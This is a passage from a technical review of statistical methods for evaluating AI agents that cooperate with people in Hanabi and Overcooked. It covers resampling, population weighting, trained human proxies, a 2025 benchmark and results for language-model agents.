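The average score for completed games can fall when an agent improves, because a better agent may complete more of the difficult games. Suppose one agent completes six games out of ten with 23 points each and scores zero in the rest. A better agent gets the same scores in those six games and completes two more with 17 points each. Its average for completed games is lower, at 21.5 instead of 23, although its overall average is higher, at 17.2 instead of 13.8. Simmons and colleagues will face the same problem when they analyse landings and crashes separately.

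A cap on the score can create an interaction between agent and skill. Suppose a better agent halves every player's shortfall from the maximum score of 25. A beginner who averages 15 gains 5 points, while an expert who averages 23 gains only 1. The agent reduces both players' shortfalls by the same proportion, but comparing their gains in points makes it look better suited to beginners. When many games reach 25, as in the second piKL3 experiment, the share of perfect games can reveal improvements that barely affect the average.

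At the low end of the scale, if newcomers lose nearly every game with either agent, equal averages show only that the game was too hard for the test to distinguish the agents. An experimenter could give newcomers more practice or use an easier version of the game, but the result would then apply to those conditions.

Resampling gives confidence intervals without assuming that the results follow a bell curve. An analyst draws people at random from the sample, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original, and then recalculates the result. The spread of results over several thousand repetitions shows how uncertain the original result is. Each time a person is drawn, all of their games must be included, because games by the same person are not independent. Fukushima and colleagues resampled participants in this way, which matters for their data because two people supplied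 over half of the human plays.

If people share decks, the analyst should resample the decks as well. Simmons and colleagues used the same approach for games between programs, where ten training runs of each method played with the same 15 partners from each group. They resampled runs and partners separately, and used each draw of partners for all the runs. Treating episodes as independent would have made their intervals several times too narrow. Resampling cannot make up for a very small group, since it only reuses the people who took part.

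### Weighting the groups

Survey researchers call the reweighting applied earlier to the piKL3 table post-stratification. An analyst can use it to estimate an agent's lead in a stated population, along with the standard error of that lead. If w is a group's share of the population, d the agent's lead in that group and s the standard error of d, then

weighted lead = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

standard error = √(w₁²s₁² + w₂²s₂² + …)

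For a population of 60% beginners, 30% intermediates and 10% experts, piKL3 would lead human expert partners by 4.0 points (standard error 2.4). For the club of serious players considered earlier, with 70% experts, the human partners would lead by 1.4 points (standard error 1.7). Neither lead is statistically significant, so the table can show that the mix of players matters, but not which partner is better for either population.

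Weighting is most useful when the sample includes enough people from every large group in the population. A group with few sampled players but a large weight adds a lot of uncertainty, which its standard error may not reflect. For example, both newcomers scored zero with human experts, so the published standard error is also zero. But two strike-outs in two games are compatible, at the 95% level, with newcomers completing up to 78% of such games.

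A mixed-effects model can improve the estimate for a small group by pulling it towards the results for the other groups. This reduces the influence of luck, but it also makes an unusual group look more typical than it is, so the model would be a poor way to find out whether newcomers need a different agent.

The analyst should choose the weights before seeing the scores, because afterwards it is too easy to find a plausible population in which a favoured agent wins.

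### Reporting the worst-served group

Even a well-chosen weighted average can favour an agent that plays badly with a minority of people, so a report should also identify the group the agent serves worst. This could be the group with the lowest score or the one that loses most compared with playing with another available partner. If newcomers are excluded, beginners have the lowest average score with piKL3, but experts are the only group that did worse with it than with human experts. The lowest score matters more if the agent would be people's only partner, and the largest loss matters more if it would replace a human.

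The lowest of several estimates tends to be too low. If an agent has the same true lead in four groups, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 3 points, the lowest estimate will be about 3 points below the true value on average. A report should therefore give confidence intervals for all the groups. New games with the group that has the lowest estimate would show whether the agent really does worse with it.

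Averages for skill groups can still hide people whom the agent suits badly. If each person plays several games with each agent, the analyst can use the random slope to estimate how many such people there are. For example, if an agent leads a rival by 2 points on average, and the lead follows a bell curve across people with a standard deviation of 3 points, about 25% of people would score higher with the rival. A larger sample would measure the 2-point lead more precisely but would not reduce that share.

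## Trained stand-ins for human players

Detecting a 1-point difference between two Hanabi agents can take more than a thousand games with each. Few labs can recruit people for that many, so many researchers test agents with human proxies instead. A proxy costs almost nothing per game, never gets tired and plays the same way with every agent. The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, a Hanabi benchmark that Dizdarević and colleagues released in 2025, includes a well-documented set of proxies.

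### From recorded games to a playing partner

Dizdarević and colleagues began with 147,621 games from hanab.live, 101,096 with two players and 46,525 with three. They first trained networks to imitate the players. At each turn, a network receives everything one player has seen so far and assigns a probability to each legal move. Training raises the probability of the move the player made. After each pass through the data, the researchers had the network play 5,000 games with copies of itself and kept the version with the highest average score.

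The imitations were brittle. The two-player versions struck out in 11% and 18% of their games with themselves, and the three-player versions in 76% and 66%. One odd move can lead to a position that few people reached, where the network has little to imitate and its next move is likely to be worse.

The researchers repaired this with reinforcement learning, in which the networks played with copies of themselves and learned from the scores. Such training can drift towards private codes, so they added a penalty for departing from the imitation. Training minimises

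(1 − λ) × game loss + λ × D

where the game loss falls as the program learns to score more, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D compares the imitation's probability p for each move with the program's probability q:

D = sum over all moves of p × ln(p / q)

Suppose the imitation splits its choice evenly between two moves. If the program makes one of them 99% of the time and the other 1%, D is about 1.6. If it instead gives 10% to a third move that people never make and splits the rest evenly between the original two, D is about 0.1. The penalty therefore mainly stops the program from abandoning moves that people make, and does less to prevent it from occasionally making moves that people don't.

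Dizdarević and colleagues made two proxies for each number of players. The two-player proxies, with λ at 0.3 and 0.2, averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points when playing with copies of themselves, about 3 and 4 points more than the imitations they came from. Nearly all of that gain came from avoiding strike-outs. Dividing each average by the share of completed games gives about 22.1 and 23.0 points per completed game for the imitations, and 22.6 and 23.0 for the proxies.

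The finished proxies strike out in at most one self-play game in a thousand. In the first piKL3 experiment, roughly 20 of the 56 games between testers and human experts seem to have ended that way. Reinforcement learning probably removed some of the blunders that imitation learning had introduced, but it may also have removed real human mistakes that an agent should be able to handle.

### Checking that the proxies play like people

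The researchers first tested how well the proxies predicted human moves in games held out of training. Both two-player proxies gave the highest probability to the actual move 63% of the time, 3 and 8 percentage points less often than their imitations. The actual move was among their four most likely choices 95% of the time, which is useful because several moves are often reasonable in Hanabi.

In a separate experiment, a program trained without the penalty matched only 33% of human moves, compared with 67% for the imitation model it started from. With λ at 0.2, it matched 63%. The highest self-play score, 23.42, came with λ at 0.13, where the program matched about 61%. Anyone building a proxy therefore has to choose between stronger play and a closer match to human moves.

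The researchers also paired the proxies with the original imitations. The imitations scored higher with a proxy than with themselves, which suggests that reinforcement learning had preserved their conventions. However, the proxies started as those imitations, so this test cannot reveal a mistake that both share.

In another check, the human players in the two-player records gave a hint on 47% of the turns when they had a token, and the proxies did so on 45% and 48%. The human players knew, on average, 44% of the colour and rank information about the cards they played, and the proxies knew 43% and 44%. These figures rule out some kinds of odd play but are weak evidence about conventions. A group that swapped the meanings of colour and rank hints could produce the same figures and still misunderstand the original players' hints.

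Finally, the researchers reviewed each move of one game between proxies and judged that 58 of the 66 moves followed the H-group conventions. Most of the other eight looked like mistakes a person might make by confusing two conventions. One game is too few to estimate an error rate, but this kind of review can find problems that don't show up in averages.

None of these checks involved a live person. Dizdarević and colleagues describe play with people as the ultimate validation of the proxies and leave it to future work.

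### The 2025 results

The organisers keep the proxies on their own server. A research team registers its evaluation and receives a key for a single run of 1,000 games. During the run, its agent sees only what a player would see. This setup prevents teams from training against the proxies, or from trying many versions and reporting the best. For training, the organisers released 1,858 two-player games and 1,221 three-player games. An optional second test measures how well an agent predicts human moves.

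The table shows the main two-player results, with strike-outs scored as zero.

| Agent | Average with the proxies | Median |
|---|---|---|
| The proxies themselves | 22.76 | 23 |
| Best response to an imitation of the full records | 22.59 | 23 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to an imitation of the released games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
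| DeepSeek-R1 with written conventions | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 without them | 5.43 | 0 |
| Imitation of the released games | 2.12 | 0 |

Off-Belief Learning used no human data. At the first level, an agent learns to interpret its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so a hint conveys only its literal content. At each later level, the agent interprets those moves as if an agent from the level below had made them. Conventions therefore develop in a fixed order rather than by chance.

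The proxies' score of 22.76 is the average of their two self-play scores. It is a reference score, not a ceiling, because a better partner for them may exist. The organisers could train a best response to the proxies themselves, but the one in the table learned from an imitation. It scored 22.59, so the ceiling with these proxies is at least about that high.

The best response to the released games scored 3.2 points less, so the additional records helped considerably. Predicting people well also did not guarantee playing well with them. Among the agents limited to the released games, the one that imitated those games had the lowest prediction error but also the lowest score.

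With 1,000 games per agent, a test would have 80% power to detect a gap as small as 1.2 points, even if scores varied as widely as those of the 56 piKL3 testers. But those games involve only two partners, trained on the same records. If an agent's lead over a rival varied between partners with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average lead measured with two randomly chosen partners would have a standard error of at least 2.1 points, however many games they played.

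DeepSeek-R1, a language model that chose every move from a written description of the game, played only 100 games. Its median score with written conventions was zero, so it scored nothing in at least 51 of them. All 991 points came from the other games, at most 49, which therefore averaged at least 20.2 points each. The model's main problem was losing games, rather than scoring too little in those it finished.

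A mistake in its instructions may have contributed. The three-player rules prompt printed in the paper gives players three hint tokens and eight lives, instead of eight hint tokens and three lives, although it later refers to losing "all three" lives. If the two-player prompt had the same error, the model may have taken too many risks.

### Newer language models

Language models have improved greatly since then. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested 17 of them in games with two to five players. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) instead had language models write programs that play Hanabi. Each model had up to two hours to write a program, test it with copies of itself and revise it. The finished program then played without the model's help.

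In self-play, the best of these programs averaged 21.93. Chirra and colleagues give the best two-player result in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* as 17.5, scored under a more generous rule that let players keep their points after striking out.

They then tested the programs with the challenge's proxies and with the Will-Hanabi bot, a hand-written program from the Hanabi community that follows the introductory H-group conventions. Some of the language models received a written description of the same conventions. The researchers also built hybrids, neural networks that learned through self-play with a penalty for departing from the moves of a language model's program.

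| Agent | With the challenge's proxies | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play with added randomness | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with written conventions | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra with written conventions | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| The partner with itself | 23.80 | 21.05 |

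These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2025. The proxies' own score is 23.80 here, compared with 22.76 before, and Off-Belief Learning averages 19.70 instead of 21.04. But within the new table, language models match the best earlier method that used no human data, and the hybrid scores higher.

The choice of partner changes the ranking. Off-Belief Learning and Claude Fable 5.1 without conventions score almost the same when partnered with the proxies, but nearly 10 points apart when partnered with the bot. Written conventions raised all four tested language models' scores by 5 to 11 points with the bot, but changed them by less than 1.5 points in either direction with the proxies. Players in the recorded games may use more advanced techniques than the introductory ones in the description.

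The first row shows that tests in which programs play only with their own kind can mislead. Separately trained copies of that agent averaged 24.43 with each other, better than any other agent in the study, yet it had the lowest scores in the table with both outside partners. The last two rows show that a partner's self-play score is not a ceiling, because the hybrid scored higher with the bot than the bot did with itself.

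Chirra and colleagues tested no human players, and they caution against treating the results as evidence of effective coordination with people in real-world settings.

### What the proxies leave out

The proxies represent one community of players, who all used H-group conventions. Their average of 23.09 in the recorded games is far above what most groups achieve. Fukushima and Puphal report that even on hanab.live, a broader sample of 425 games averaged 18.52, compared with about 23.4 for the challenge's released games, which include no strike-outs and no score below 13. An agent designed for beginners could do well with these proxies and still fail with its users.

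Imitation can also miss conventions that people rarely use. In one such convention, a hint touches one card but prompts the partner to play another. Fukushima and Puphal found 193 plays in which a person received a colour hint about one card and then played a card that no hint had touched. Based on the literal content of the hints, 70% of these plays would be expected to fail, but only 6% did.

The researchers trained a model to imitate the players in 1,700 of the challenge's released games, to see whether it would learn such habits. It struck out in every game with itself, so they paired it with an Off-Belief Learning agent. After a colour hint on its newest card, the model played that card about as successfully as a strong agent did. It had also learned to play cards that no hint had touched, but not when to play them. When a colour hint pointed to a different card, its plays failed about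 6 percentage points more often than expected from the literal content of the hints, whereas people's failed 61 points less often.

The challenge's own proxies may do better, because they learned from far more games and then improved through self-play. Fukushima and Puphal did not test them, but found that imitations of an artificial player reproduced its conventions more closely as the number of games grew from 1,858 to 20,000. Still, if a proxy missed a convention that accounts for one play in a hundred, an average match of 63% of moves would barely change.

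A proxy also learns nothing from one game to the next. It can respond to an unusual partner within a game, because its network takes account of everything that has happened so far in that game. But a person might remember from the first game that the agent's rank hints meant "play this card" and do better in the second.

Siu and colleagues point out that agents trained on human records probably do not capture how people change their effort or strategy when they lose trust in a partner. The records come from games between people, so they contain few examples of someone dealing with a partner that repeatedly makes strange moves.

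Some evidence suggests that people play differently with different agents. In the older games that Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed, people's plays failed most often with the agent that gave hints without considering what they would prompt people to do. The same difference appeared among people who had played with more than one agent. A proxy trained only on games between pairs of people must extrapolate to predict how people would respond to such an agent.

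### From a proxy to real people in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested the same kinds of agent with both a proxy and people. Their proxies were trained on much less data than the Hanabi ones and needed more adjustment. The researchers discarded recorded games with very low scores and made a proxy move at random if it had stood still for three timesteps. Most of the proxies still played much worse than an average person on the Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit layouts.

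An agent trained with an imitation of people did better with the test proxy than two agents trained without human data. Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent with the test proxy itself, and it scored higher still. The gap between its score and the imitation-trained agent's showed how much the latter lost because its training partner differed from its test partner.

Sixty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then each played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agent trained with an imitation of people had the highest average score on three layouts and about the same average as the better of the other two agents on the remaining two. Tests with the proxy had therefore correctly predicted the best agent overall but overestimated its lead.

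The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Carroll and colleagues reported F(2, 224) = 6.49, with p below 0.01. With 60 people in three separate groups, the second number in brackets should be 57. It is 224 because the analysis counted several games by the same person as separate evidence. If 30% of the variation in scores came from differences between people, the corrected F would be about 3.0 and p about 0.06.

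The researchers suspect that the lead shrank because people adapted. In Cramped Room, the agents trained without human data always took the same route to deliver a soup, even when their partner was in the way. People learned to stay clear, which the proxy could not do. This helped those agents more than the agent trained with an imitation of people, which required less adjustment. A proxy that cannot learn may therefore be biased against agents whose habits are odd but easy for people to learn.

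Wang and colleagues made the other direct comparison for Overcooked. Their human proxy ranked five training methods much as people's scores did on one layout, but less reliably on another. The two studies suggest that proxies can identify large differences between agents but are less reliable for small ones.

### Scores and preferences in Hanabi

A test without people might predict how many points people will score with an agent or how much they will like playing with it, which are separate outcomes. Fukushima and colleagues report that in a 2021 study by Siu and colleagues, people preferred rule-based agents to learned ones even though the scores were similar.

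In 2025, Siu and colleagues examined preferences on a larger scale. They first had a wide range of Hanabi agents play with each other, and measured the agents' scores and habits. Each of 241 human players then rated two agents, from a pool of eight that included one that moved at random, on statements such as "I trust the bot to do the right thing". The researchers added six of these ratings into a teamwork rating and compared it with the agents' measured scores and habits.

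| Measurement | Correlation with teamwork rating, all agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the person | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with unrelated agents | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Variety of its moves | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| How often it discarded a card it knew was playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

The random agent inflates several correlations because it scored very badly and people disliked it. Without it, a person's score with an agent accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ratings (a correlation of 0.20, squared). An extra 10 points in Hanabi went with a rise of about 2 points on a 35-point rating scale, even though people were paid $1 for each point of their average score.

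Agents' scores with unrelated agents had no detectable relationship with people's ratings of them. Two learned agents scored highest, at just over 16 points, but received low ratings. Agents trained with Off-Belief Learning received some of the highest ratings, so people can like a learned agent at least as much as a rule-based one.

People seemed to notice moves that looked senseless. They could press a button to mark their partner's last move as questionable. In 43% of the cases where they marked a card the agent had played, the information available to the agent had already shown that the card was unplayable. Such a move can be harmless, or even useful, late in a game with lives to spare, but it may still damage trust.

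The exact order of the measurements in the table is uncertain. Every measurement except the score with the person has one value per agent, so excluding the random agent leaves only seven values to compare with the ratings, but the published p-values treat several hundred ratings as separate evidence. With so few agents, one popular agent that happened to vary its moves could produce much of a correlation.

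The study also does not show whether agents' scores with unrelated agents predict their scores with people, because its main analysis, including the correlation of 0.05, compares every measurement with ratings. Comparing the two sets of scores directly in the same data could answer that question, although eight agents would again be a small sample. Simmons and colleagues plan a study with 100 people that will also compare scores with artificial and human partners.

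### Screening with proxies, then testing with people

Proxies are most useful for reducing a long list of agents to a few that are worth testing with people. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Collect several proxies that differ in skill and conventions. At least one should come from the games of the people who will use the agent. None should come from records that any of the agents trained on, which is why Carroll and colleagues split their games in half.
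2. Have a few people from the target pool play with each proxy and with each other. If people average 15 points together but 20 with a proxy, or strike out far less often with it, the proxy is a better partner than a typical member of the pool.
3. Run every agent with every proxy, and report the scores and strike-outs separately. An average over proxies would depend on how many of each kind the evaluator happened to have.
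4. Drop agents that do clearly worse than another agent with every proxy. Keep those whose rank depends on the proxy, along with one agent that did badly, to check whether the screening rejects agents that people would do well with.
5. Write down the expected order, then test the remaining agents with people from the target pool. Record scores and ratings separately.

In the table from Chirra and colleagues, this rule would eliminate the self-play agent with added randomness, which scores lower than every other agent with both partners. The hybrid scores highest with both, so under a strict reading only the hybrid would reach the final test. It would be wiser to include Off-Belief Learning and Claude Fable 5.1 with written conventions too. Which of these two scores higher depends on the partner, so a test with people would show which partner better predicts their order with humans.

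A final test with more agents can give stronger evidence about the proxies. With three agents, a random guess gives the right order one time in six, so agreement is weak evidence that the screening works. With five, the chance is one in 120, but the test needs more games. It also needs enough people to tell the agents apart. Under the assumptions used earlier, 65 people who each play three games with every agent are enough to detect a 2-point difference between two agents.

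If people and proxies disagree more than chance would explain, the evaluator should rely on the results with people. The games those people played with the agents can help improve the proxies, since they show how people respond to these agents and not only to each other. The evaluator then has to check the improved proxies against results from different people, because a proxy trained on the first group's games would match that group's results too easily.
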